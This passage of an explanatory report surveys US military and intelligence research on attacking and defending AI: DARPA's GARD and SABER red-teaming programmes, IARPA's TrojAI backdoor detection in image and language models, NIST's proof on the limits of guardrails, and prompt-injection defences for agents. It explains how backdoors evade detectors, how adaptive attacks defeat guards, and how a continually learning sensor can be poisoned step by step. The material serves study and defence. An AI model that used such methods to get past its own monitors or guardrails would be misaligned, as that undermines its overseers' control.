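Much of GARD's published output helps researchers test defences more strictly. In December 2021, DARPA released a set of free tools built by Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research (DARPA, 2021). Armory is a testbed that runs defences against known attacks under repeatable conditions. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that began outside GARD and that the programme expanded. The APRICOT dataset lets researchers test object detectors against physical patches.

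Google Research contributed a set of "test dummies", defences built on common ideas but known to be broken. Researchers practise by working out why each one fails. Bruce Draper, who by then managed GARD, compared the approach to cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them.

GARD wound down in fiscal year 2024. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it that year and requested nothing for the next. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA said that the Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools and could adapt them for military use. He called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art" but gave no scores to compare with the 2019 targets. The handover provides little evidence of how well the tools protect the Pentagon's systems.

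A year later, DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders for its SABER red-teaming programme that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

### A guarantee within a fixed distance

*Randomised smoothing* provides a mathematical guarantee against one kind of change to an image, and no later attack can overturn that guarantee. The defender adds different random noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer.

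Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change if the attacker moves the image by less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the guaranteed distance. To find how far an attacker has moved an image, square the change to each number in it, add up the squares and take the square root.
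- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which sets its strength.
- pA is the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. The defender uses a cautious estimate that is probably too low.
- pB is the probability of the second most common answer, for which the defender uses an estimate that is probably too high.
- Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 percent of the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

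The formula describes the worst case. When an attacker moves an image by R, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap. At worst, the move lowers the leading answer's position on the bell curve by R/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The guarantee ends where the two answers tie:

Φ⁻¹(pA) − R/σ = Φ⁻¹(pB) + R/σ

Solving this for R gives the formula. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

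This is a small distance. In a photograph made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, an attacker who spread the change evenly could move each number by about 0.012, or three steps out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which already exceeds the limit. A printed patch or a decoy placed in the scene goes far beyond it. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned training data, and it means only that the model's answer will stay the same, not that the answer is correct.

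Stronger noise can extend the distance, but it also obscures the image and makes the model less accurate. On a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct answer for 49 percent of images against changes smaller than 0.5. The method must also run the model many times on each image, which a fast-moving weapon might not have time for.

DARPA's AI Quantified programme seeks mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do across whole classes of problems. Such a guarantee would be more useful to a commander than one expressed as a distance in pixel values, but it is much harder to prove and remains a research goal.

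### Looking for backdoors

A smoothed or adversarially trained model can still contain a backdoor that someone planted before the defender received the model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took on this problem in its TrojAI programme. It published the call for proposals in May 2019, started work in 2020 and extended the programme in 2022.

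IARPA wanted software that could inspect a finished model and predict whether it contained a backdoor. According to Route Fifty's *Identifying Trojans in AI*, a detector would have access to the model's code and structure and perhaps a few examples of valid data. NIST built collections of clean and backdoored models, kept the test models secret and posted the results on a public leaderboard.

Early backdoor detectors were weak. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, tested a well-known detector on backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, and it flagged a problem about 18 percent of the time.

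*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches that later did better. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computation but was arguably the more successful of the two in the programme's tests.

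A team led from Purdue University applied trigger inversion to models that locate objects in images. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model because they had to consider every object, position and possible label, but NIST allowed ten minutes. The team's scanner, ODSCAN, picked out the most likely combinations and then dropped those that responded weakly. On 594 models, about half with backdoors, it classified 94 percent correctly, compared with 61 percent for adapted versions of earlier methods.

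For language models, the same team searched for the hidden response instead of the trigger. A model with a backdoor that always produces one fixed response has learned to follow each word of that response with the next. The team's detector, BAIT, places each word in the model's vocabulary after a range of ordinary prompts and checks how the model continues. If one word keeps leading to the same sequence whatever the prompt, the model probably has a backdoor.

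The programme scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. BAIT averaged 0.98 on 125 language models and scored 1 in NIST's test. NIST then changed the test, and BAIT scored 1 again on its first try.

These perfect scores depended on the kind of backdoor. NIST had included only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference. But an attacker who can use a trigger many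 times does not need one that works every time. BAIT also assumes a fixed response, so it might miss a backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code.

A model that nobody has tampered with may still learn a shortcut, such as that cows always stand on grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Detectors often mistook such models for backdoored ones. A false alarm of this kind is a useful warning that the model is weak, but it cannot show whether anyone tampered with it.

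Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. In one experiment, the Purdue team used the triggers it had recovered to cut the success rate of backdoors in text models from 98.7 to 5.8 percent. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem, because nobody can be sure that a treated model is clean. They also recommend checking where models and data come from, filtering inputs and monitoring models in use. The programme did not cover AI agents or models with more than 7 billion parameters. Today's frontier models are far larger and may be the ones a military most wants to buy.

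### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

Frontier models usually rely on guardrails, which are rules and filters that block forbidden requests or answers. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's vocabulary of attacks, published a proof about the limits of guardrails in *IEEE Security & Privacy* on 14 May 2026, and NIST announced it in June.

The earlier manuscript, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), treats every prompt as a string of characters and every guardrail as a program that accepts a statement only if it can check a proof of that statement. Vassilev assumes at first that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. Under these assumptions, a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless request in front of it and telling the model to ignore that request.

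The proof adapts an argument from mathematical logic that goes back to Kurt Gödel's 1931 work. The statement "no program of n bits or fewer can print this forbidden prompt" must be true of some forbidden prompts, because only a finite number of programs are that short. If the guardrail could confirm the statement for one of them, a program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first confirmed case and print that prompt.

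This search program needs only the number n and a fixed set of instructions. If n is one million, writing it down takes about 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the guardrail can never confirm.

The argument does not establish NIST's conclusion that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The statement that the guardrail cannot prove is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. For example, a simple text search can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", even though unprovable statements of this kind exist for those prompts too. A guardrail that blocks every prompt also cannot be evaded,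 although it makes the model unusable.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a more exact limit in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. This is possible for a list of banned phrases but not for a ban on programs that would do harm when run, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. A guard that catches every harmful program must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

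So NIST's conclusion holds for many rules that define harm by meaning or effect, provided that the guard must also let all acceptable material through. This does not mean that guardrails fail often. Amer and colleagues point out that their proof sets no minimum error rate, and Vassilev notes that his gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works.

Real models also accept only prompts of limited length, so a complete list of forbidden prompts could exist in principle. Vassilev extends his theorem to this case, but he is more convincing when he makes the practical point that there are far too many possible prompts to test them all.

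Some military safeguards may avoid the problem by controlling actions instead of text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a named set of actions if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. Such a monitor could block an AI agent from sending a particular command without detecting every message that might persuade the agent to try.

Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find. This may work against criminals, but Vassilev says that finding unknown flaws in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a state, and an opposing military has those resources. A drone that has lost contact with its base also cannot receive guardrail updates.

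### How well current defences do

Defences for language models have followed the same pattern as image defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed adaptive attacks against 12 recent defences. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Some developers now include an adaptive attacker in training. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard that protects web-browsing agents from prompt injection. For each website, an AI model writes hidden instructions until it has ten that fool the current guard. A checker discards instructions that are implausible or would not serve the attacker's goal. The guard then trains on the successful ones and learns to report where in the page the instruction was hidden. This is adversarial training applied to text, and it has a similar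 limit, since the guard trains only against attacks that the attacking model can generate.

*CausalArmor* (2026) reports strong results for a defence that traces which piece of text caused an agent's action. In the test, an attacker could read the user's conversation with the agent and rewrite entries in a database the agent relied on. Without a defence, attacks on an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.87 percent of the time. CausalArmor cut this to 3.65 percent, while the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.57 to 70.96. A rival filter, PiGuard, allowed 5.57 percent of attacks but lowered that score to 55.13.

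The attacker in this test tailored the instructions to the conversation. An attacker who had also studied CausalArmor and practised getting past it would be a harder test. Even at a 3.65 percent success rate per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

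## How does DARPA build and measure attacks on military AI?

DARPA's main public programme for attacking military AI is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA is paying companies to build attacks on the self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the US military may soon use. A government team then tries the attacks in the field and scores them by how much damage they do, how long they take and what they cost. Unlike GARD, which worked on defending models, SABER attacks complete machines and leaves others to fix the weaknesses it finds.

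Sherman (2025) reported in *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* that the agency announced SABER on 29 January 2025. DARPA issued the call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), on 12 March.

### Why DARPA considers the risks unknown

DARPA calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" on its *SABER* programme page. Researchers have been fooling AI models for more than a decade, but mostly under conditions that favour the attacker, who often knows everything about the model and controls its exact input.

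On a battlefield, an attacker has to obtain that knowledge or manage without it. The altered input also has to reach the sensor despite weather, glare and changes in distance and angle. In the Jeep test described earlier, printed patches were much less effective outdoors than on a computer. DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper limit on the damage, and wants to know how close a real attacker could get to that limit.

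This is reasonable for a single method of attack. But laboratory tests could also underestimate the danger because they rarely combine methods, such as theft of a model followed by deception. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), SABER's manager, Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said the agency had not fully explored how an opponent could combine different attacks. Others may have run such tests in secret, which his public remarks and the programme's web page would not necessarily show.

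The Pentagon has an established procedure for testing a system's cybersecurity, which ends with a team playing the attacker, but it lacked the means to test AI in the same way. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, wrote that it had no adequate tools, practised methods of attack, test range, or rules for certifying the teams.

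### What counts as an attack

An *AI attack effect*, in DARPA's terms, is the change that an attack causes in an AI system's output or operation. An *AI kill chain* is the sequence of steps that delivers this effect. SABER's kill chains can combine four routes:

- Physical attacks change what the sensors pick up, for example with a printed pattern on a material that resists glare.
- Adversarial AI attacks use an input that someone has calculated to mislead the model, as in the warship example.
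- Cyber attacks break into computers to copy the model's weights or tamper with its training data.
- Electronic warfare emits energy that disturbs the sensors.

The call for proposals outlines a possible attack in which attackers get into the data store that developers use to retrain a vehicle's vision models, and poison the data. The vehicle then performs badly in one environment but still does well on the test range, so its developers have no reason to suspect anything.

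The attack has to work through the AI, however the red team gets in. The red team may break into a vehicle's computer and alter the model's weights so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but it may not take over the steering directly. Using AI to help with ordinary hacking is also out of scope. DARPA presumably drew the line there because existing cybersecurity tests already cover ordinary break-ins. But a real enemy would use whatever attack was easiest, so a vehicle that did well in SABER could still be easy to disable.

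DARPA wants the red team to look well beyond the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had focused too much on the model. His slides mark eight places where an attacker could interfere with an AI system, including the environment where it gathers training data, its sensors, the links that carry their readings, the database and the finished model.

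### Who attacks and who measures

DARPA divides the participants into three technical teams:

- Technical Team 1 consists of contractors. Several develop attack techniques, and one combines those techniques into a toolkit.
- Technical Team 2, the blue team, supplies the vehicles and drones. Its members come from existing projects that DARPA or other parts of the government already fund.
- Technical Team 3 is a government team, which may include experts from national laboratories and university research centres. It plans the exercises, helps develop attacks, carries them out and assesses the results.

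The contractors and the government team together make up the AI red team. Bastian wants an AI agent to eventually study a system and recommend which techniques the red team should use on it.

Under this arrangement, the government team evaluates its own work. DARPA had barred GARD's evaluators from working on defences to avoid that. In SABER, the people who measure an attack have also helped develop it and carried it out, and DARPA acknowledges that the score reflects their performance more directly than the contractors'. Nothing suggests that they would cheat, but they will have to make many small decisions, such as which runs to count and how to estimate an attack's cost, and a separate evaluator would have no stake in those.

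### The two exercises

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain | Rotary-wing drone that can carry out a mission by itself |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, laser ranging and radar | Cameras and thermal imaging |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Reduce the share of missions, such as reconnaissance or strikes, that succeed |
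| Likely location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment the red team may use only existing tools, and the result becomes the baseline. The team uses the contractors' new tools from the second experiment onwards.

The red team attacks the ground vehicle by trying to corrupt its AI's picture of the surroundings. If the AI is wrong about the vehicle's position or what lies ahead, it plans worse routes and the vehicle may slow down.

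Developers are adding AI to drones so that they can finish a mission after an enemy jams the link to the operator. For the drone exercise, Bastian sketched an attack that exploits this defence, in which the red team cuts off the operator's control and then feeds misleading data to the AI that takes over.

In its call for proposals, DARPA said the red team would receive no passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors. It later qualified this in its replies to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), saying it planned to vary the red team's access from white-box through grey-box and black-box to "hidden-box". DARPA did not define "hidden-box", which presumably means even less access than black-box.

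The comparison would show how much protection the military gets from keeping a model secret, which could make it one of SABER's most useful results. Secrecy helped only a little in RAND's laboratory tests, but it may help more when an attacker has to use a printed sheet outdoors.

DARPA set other conditions that make the exercises more realistic. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, so fooling a camera may not be enough. A person supervises the machine, and the score is also meant to reflect the attack's effect on that person's decisions. DARPA planned to test data poisoning but would not promise that the blue team would train on poisoned data. However, bidders could assume that each machine operates alone rather than in a swarm.

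Bastian argued that attack methods developed on these two machines should also work on new battlefield systems, because the two differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement. This is plausible for other vehicles and drones that navigate mainly by sight. But two machines are a small sample, and testing on them would reveal little about systems such as a submarine's sonar.

### How DARPA scores an attack

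DARPA calls its score the AI Red Team Effectiveness Metric (ARTE):

ARTE = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the share of its normal performance that the target keeps under attack. If an attack halves a vehicle's average speed, P is 0.5.
- T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- C is the cost, on a similar scale. It includes computing and, according to DARPA, research and development.
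- θP, θT and θC are weights that set how much each of these matters. They add up to 1.

An attacker wants P, T and C to be low. The formula divides 1 by their weighted average, so a better attack gets a higher score. The lowest possible score is 1, for an attack that takes the maximum time, costs the maximum amount and does no damage. The score has no upper limit. DARPA wants ARTE to rise 10 percent above the baseline by the third month of each exercise, 20 percent by the sixth and 40 percent by the ninth.

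In an invented example, all three weights are 1/3. The baseline attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 16 kilometres per hour, so P is 0.8, while T and C are both 0.5. The weighted average is

(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.6

and ARTE is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A 40 percent rise would bring it to 2.33, which requires a weighted average of about 0.43. If the attack still takes as long and costs as much, P has to fall to about 0.29. The vehicle would then be moving at less than 6 kilometres per hour.

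The red team could also leave the vehicle at 16 kilometres per hour and make the attack cheaper and faster. Halving both time and cost gives

(0.8 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.43

and an ARTE of about 2.31, which is 38 percent above the baseline. The team would almost reach DARPA's final target with an attack that did no more damage than the first one.

Counting time and cost makes sense because enemies also have deadlines and budgets. An attack that costs half as much is a greater threat because an enemy can afford to use it more often. DARPA designed the score to bring out a range of workable trade-offs rather than a single best attack. But it would have to publish P, T and C separately to show whether a 40 percent rise in ARTE came from more damaging attacks or just cheaper ones.

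The score also depends on the weights. If performance has a weight of 0.8 and time and cost have 0.1 each, halving time and cost raises the score by only about 7 percent, while cutting P from 0.8 to about 0.54 is enough for the full 40 percent. DARPA planned to set the weights to suit each exercise, so scores from the ground and drone exercises may not be comparable.

DARPA also left the scales for time and cost undefined until after each baseline experiment. The choice of scales can make the target easy or nearly impossible to reach. In the example with equal weights, suppose the baseline attack was already at the maximum for both time and cost. Without savings on either, the team could reach a 40 percent rise only by stopping the vehicle completely.

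### What a higher score would leave open

SABER is meant to test whether a red team with the new tools can assess battlefield AI better than a team without them. The published plan has one red team return to the same kind of machine four times in nine months. It omits the obvious test, which would be to give the tools to one of two similar teams and compare the results. The team would probably improve with practice even if the tools were useless, and ARTE cannot separate that improvement from any the tools produce.

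Bastian planned to test the ground vehicle in increasingly difficult surroundings, which would slow it down even without an attack. Because P is a ratio, it can correct for this, but only if the evaluators remeasure the vehicle's normal speed on the same ground used for the attack.

ARTE also has no term for stealth. DARPA said the exercises would look at how noticeable the attacks are, but an attack that an operator spots within seconds can score the same as one that nobody detects. Stealth can matter a great deal because an operator who notices an attack can switch to manual control.

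For the drone exercise, the slides for bidders confusingly give the ratio P as the mission failure rate divided by the normal success rate. Taken literally, this would make P rise and the score fall as the attack became more damaging. The call for proposals avoids the problem by comparing the same measure with and without an attack.

Bastian also proposed 1 divided by the score as a rough measure of security risk. This seems backwards, because a more effective attack raises the score and so lowers the measured risk. The score itself would be a more natural choice.

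### Is SABER a protective programme?

DARPA presents SABER as protection for American forces. Bastian said soldiers deserve to know that their AI is secure, and the programme's name begins with "securing". The trade press also described it as protection, as in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company with a SABER contract, announced that it would develop techniques to protect against attacks, and later in the same announcement said it was leading the development of physical-world attack techniques.

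When a bidder asked whether SABER covered only methods of attack or also defences, DARPA replied that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities but "not interested in defense". Making the blue team's machines more robust was out of scope, although DARPA said it would certainly share feedback with the blue team.

SABER therefore protects American forces only if somebody acts on its findings. Its budget pays for the initial test, but the blue team's developers would have to find the money and time for repairs in their own projects. The red team gets no credit under ARTE for a weakness that somebody later fixes.

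Another bidder asked about ways of attacking "adversarial" drones that use AI, and DARPA said these were certainly within scope. The bidder probably meant an enemy's drones, although the word could also describe the opposing side in an exercise. DARPA was therefore willing to consider such proposals, but its answer is not evidence that any contractor is working on one. The planned exercises use only American machines.

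SABER's list of intended users suggests both defensive and offensive uses. DARPA named the Pentagon's office for operational testing, an Army office that provides simulated threats for tests, and US Cyber Command. Bastian later mentioned the National Security Agency as a partner too. The testing offices would presumably use SABER's tools to examine American systems. Cyber Command defends military networks and attacks those of opponents, and could use the tools in either role. The public documents do not show which role was intended.

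Some of the features that make SABER a realistic test would also make its products useful as weapons. DARPA wants attacks that work with little knowledge of the target and against many kinds of system, and American forces would need attacks with both qualities to use against an enemy's drone. The main obstacle would be that foreign models differ from American ones. Bastian also linked attack and defence when he told SIGNAL Media that anyone who wanted to "defeat or protect" an AI system would have to look beyond the model.

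SABER is more accurately described as attack research on American systems, with protection as its stated purpose. If the programme succeeds, it is certain to produce attack tools, but its protective value depends on repairs that it does not pay for.

### What SABER does not test, and what may stay secret

SABER covers only discriminative models, which classify or detect things. DARPA told one bidder that language models and other large general-purpose models were out of scope, and told another to expect a "small" model on board the drone. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the reason was that industry was already red-teaming generative AI but not the older kind of machine learning in battlefield systems. DARPA also expected the older kind to be common in near-future military systems. SABER's results will therefore provide little evidence about AI agents that plan operations or read intelligence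 reports.

SABER's work ranges from unclassified to SECRET. Anyone who takes part in the field experiments needs at least a SECRET clearance, and techniques classified above SECRET are out of scope. If the US has such techniques for attacking AI, SABER will not measure them, and its scores could understate what the most capable attackers can do.

DARPA must also review and approve any publication before a contractor or university submits it. It has good reason to withhold details, since a full account of how to stop an American vehicle would help an enemy stop one. But outside researchers will not be able to check the scores unless DARPA releases enough information, and a government team that assesses its own attacks would benefit from outside checks.

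### Contracts and progress

Public records and announcements identify three contractors. HigherGov, which republishes federal contract data, lists contracts with Lockheed Martin (*HR001126CE029*, 2026) and BAE Systems (*HR001126CE030*, 2026). Kitware announced its own contract.

| Contractor | Value | Dates | Published role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Up to $4,699,075 | 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028 | Not stated |
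| BAE Systems | Up to $3,888,370 | 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028 | Physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare techniques |
| Kitware | $4 million | Two years; announced 4 May 2026 | Physical-world attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as a partner |

The three contracts come to about $12.6 million. DARPA may have signed others, and it has not publicly identified the contractor that will build the toolkit. The competition drew 51 bids. DARPA is reimbursing BAE's costs instead of paying a fixed price. According to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice for the BAE contract, it did so because the research was too uncertain to price in advance and there was little or no past work from which to estimate the effort.

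DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the Lockheed Martin and BAE contracts began about three months later, on 1 February 2026. If February 2026 was the programme's first month, the ground-vehicle exercise would have begun in June, with experiments in June, August and November and the last one due in February 2027. December 2026, month 11, would fall within that exercise. The drone exercise would then run from March to November 2027.

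These dates come from combining the contracts with the schedule in the call for proposals. DARPA has not confirmed them, and the programme could be running later than they suggest, particularly if Kitware's contract started after the other two. DARPA does not appear to have published a baseline score or any other result from the experiments.

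## What does the Office of Naval Research contribute?

DARPA's SABER exercises leave out ships and their sensors, which are closer to ONR's work. ONR's July 2026 strategy (Office of Naval Research, 2026) lists "Adversarial AI and Autonomy" as a research area but gives no description, budget or list of projects. Outsiders have to infer what ONR does in this area mainly from its calls for proposals.

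### The "Only ONR" test

ONR's chief, Rachel Riley, wants the agency to concentrate on "Only ONR" problems. Solving such a problem must make entirely new capabilities possible, not just improve existing ones, and the problem must be so specific to the Navy that companies see no large market in it. ONR applies this test loosely to basic research, which seldom attracts investors, and more strictly as a technology gets closer to use. It plans to drop projects that fail the test.

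In Defense One's *Navy scientists seek tech breakthroughs in areas that companies ignore* (2026), Riley asks what industry "cannot or will not solve". One of her examples is AI whose reasoning a commander can follow. A wrong answer may do a company little harm, but it could kill people in a military operation. DARPA is working on this too. DARPA (2026) lists the study of models' inner workings as one of three priorities of AI Forge, its university programme on frontier models, and promises not to duplicate commercial work.

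ONR has not published how AI security projects fare under the test, but some results are fairly easy to guess. A project to defend commercial agents against prompt injection would probably fail, because the companies that sell the agents have their own reasons to pay for that work. A project to protect a sonar classifier from deception would probably pass. Companies that survey the seabed for cable routes also use sonar, but nobody is trying to disguise the seabed from them, whereas a navy looking for mines has an opponent who may try to disguise them.

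Under this test, ONR could also neglect the weaknesses of commercial language models, even though the Navy takes on those weaknesses when it buys one. To apply the test, ONR also has to know what companies are doing, and Riley admitted that the agency had not surveyed private research well. ONR now plans yearly meetings with industry in each of its 11 focus areas, partly to learn which problems companies are already solving.

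### Misleading an opponent's planning software

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) clearly requested counter-AI in *Science of Artificial Intelligence*, a call announced in October 2022, according to Intelligence Community News' *ONR posts artificial intelligence research BAA* (2022). Most of the relevant topic concerns software to help American staff plan missions. Staff typically have time to consider only three courses of action for each side, so ONR wanted software that could generate and rank many more, judge how a mission was going and raise an alert when the enemy changed its course of action.

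ONR then assumed that an opponent might use similar software, and asked how to mislead that software. Researchers would look for the smallest set of actions that made the opponent's model wrongly estimate the state of the mission. "Smallest" could mean the least time, the fewest resources, the lowest risk to American objectives or some combination.

This is an evasion attack that uses events instead of pixels. In the image attacks described earlier, the attacker could make only small changes and looked for the most harmful ones. Here the attacker looks for the cheapest actions that cause an error:

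minimise cost(a), provided that f(s(a)) differs from the true state

The symbol a stands for a set of actions, s(a) for what the opponent's sensors pick up as a result, and f for the opponent's model.

In an invented example, the model adds up points for signs that a landing is approaching and reports one if the total exceeds 10. A fleet's supply ships add 6 points, its radio traffic 5 and its patrol flights 3, for a total of 14. Holding back the supply ships would lower the total to 8 but delay the landing by four days. Radio silence would lower it to 9 and delay the landing by one day. Grounding the patrols would delay the landing by only half a day, but the total would still be 11. Of the two actions that would each prevent a report, radio silence causes the shorter delay.

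Commanders used decoys and radio silence long before AI. The calculation is new, and it depends on knowing how the opponent's model assigns scores. American researchers would have to obtain the model or practise on a substitute. ONR allowed them to use data from computer games such as StarCraft, or from unclassified mission simulators, so a good result might show only that the method works in a game. A real opponent's staff might also have other intelligence that contradicted the model.

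In its earlier *Science of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which had no topic on attacking AI, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) sought ways to discover an enemy commander's biases by comparing the commander's decisions with a computed best plan. ONR wanted to exploit those biases and to build training software that behaved like a particular opponent. By 2022, it was also interested in the commander's software.

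### Poisoning a sensor that keeps learning

*Defeating Cognitive Sensors* (2019), a Navy SBIR request to small companies, is more openly offensive. It came from the Naval Air Systems Command, which is responsible for the Navy's aircraft, not from ONR. The command wanted to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's neural-network sensors and, "by association", to protect American ones.

Many of these sensors keep training on the signals they receive during operations, without a person labelling the data. This helps them adapt to unfamiliar equipment, but it also lets an enemy influence their training data. An enemy may be able to poison a sensor by transmitting the right signals, without breaking into a network.

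Suppose a receiver accepts any signal within 10 units of its running average, which starts at 100. After each accepted signal, it moves the average a tenth of the way towards that signal. At first, a signal at 150 would set off an alarm. The enemy instead sends 109, which moves the average to 100.9, then 109.9, and keeps sending signals 9 units above the current average. Each one raises the average by 0.9. After 45 signals the average is 140.5, so the receiver accepts a signal at 150.

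This assumes that no ordinary signals pull the average back. The defender could also compare the average with a fixed reference, but the sensor would then lose some of its ability to adapt, which the command wanted to keep.

Companies would begin with an unclassified demonstration, then test their methods in realistic scenarios, possibly against enemy radar and electronic warfare systems. The command planned to assess how easy each method was to use, how badly it degraded the sensor and how well it adapted. It warned that the realistic tests might become classified, so the public may never learn whether the methods worked or whether the Navy adopted any of them.

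ONR funds research on deceiving radars and radios, a practice older than counter-AI, for instance through its *Enabling Technologies for Electronic Warfare and Surveillance* (2024). Intelligence Community News' *ONR seeks EW, ISR proposals* describes the aim as "exploiting, deceiving, or denying enemy use of the spectrum". As more sensors use learned models to interpret signals, this research will probably overlap with counter-AI.

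### Protecting ships and checking models

The Office of Naval Research's *Applied Cyber Resiliency* page describes a defensive programme to keep naval software running during an attack. The programme covers computing in general, not AI models in particular. Ships often run old software for which nobody has the source code, and at sea they may have a poor connection and no security specialist to call on.

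ONR wants automatic defences that remove the causes of weaknesses instead of recognising known attacks. Researchers can analyse and rewrite a program's machine code directly. They might remove functions that a ship never uses, or arrange the code differently on each ship so that an attack written for one fails on another. ONR also wants control systems that stop an attacker who gets in from forcing the machinery into an unsafe state.

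These measures could make it harder to steal or tamper with a ship's AI model. They would not stop an evasion attack, which reaches the model as an ordinary sensor reading. Varying the models from ship to ship would help less than varying the code, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025), a call to universities issued jointly with the Army and Air Force research offices, includes an ONR topic on evaluating and monitoring generative AI. ONR compared this to examining a brain, since doctors can detect disorders without fully understanding how a brain works. It wanted a similar set of tests that would work quickly on any trained model. One test might check whether a model's answers stay consistent when the user rewords a question.

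ONR also wanted continuous monitoring that could detect tampering, although a backdoor would be hard to catch this way.

This topic does not fit the "Only ONR" test well, since AI companies have good reasons to evaluate their own models. But ONR pointed out that only a handful of companies could afford enough human evaluators and the process was not very transparent. A buyer such as the Navy has reason to want tests that do not depend on the seller.

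ONR offered an average of up to $1.5 million a year for five years, or $7.5 million in total, for research on this topic, but it may not have funded any. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced $150 million for 20 teams, which reviewers had chosen from 74 full proposals, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). The call had 22 topics, so at least two received nothing.

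### What researchers can publish

The same call explains which results are likely to become public. The Pentagon generally does not restrict the publication of unclassified basic research, or of unclassified applied research done on a university campus. Applied research elsewhere and work on prototypes do not have this protection, so outsiders tend to learn less as work gets closer to use on a ship or in a weapon.

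Even the Office of Naval Research's public descriptions of basic research are of limited help. Its *Machine Learning, Reasoning and Intelligence* page calls for "street smart" agents that can cope when the rules are unclear and other actors do not take turns, but it does not mention deliberate attacks on the agents' models.

The published studies below give an idea of how sonar and radar models can be deceived. ONR is not known to have funded them, so they are not evidence of its achievements.

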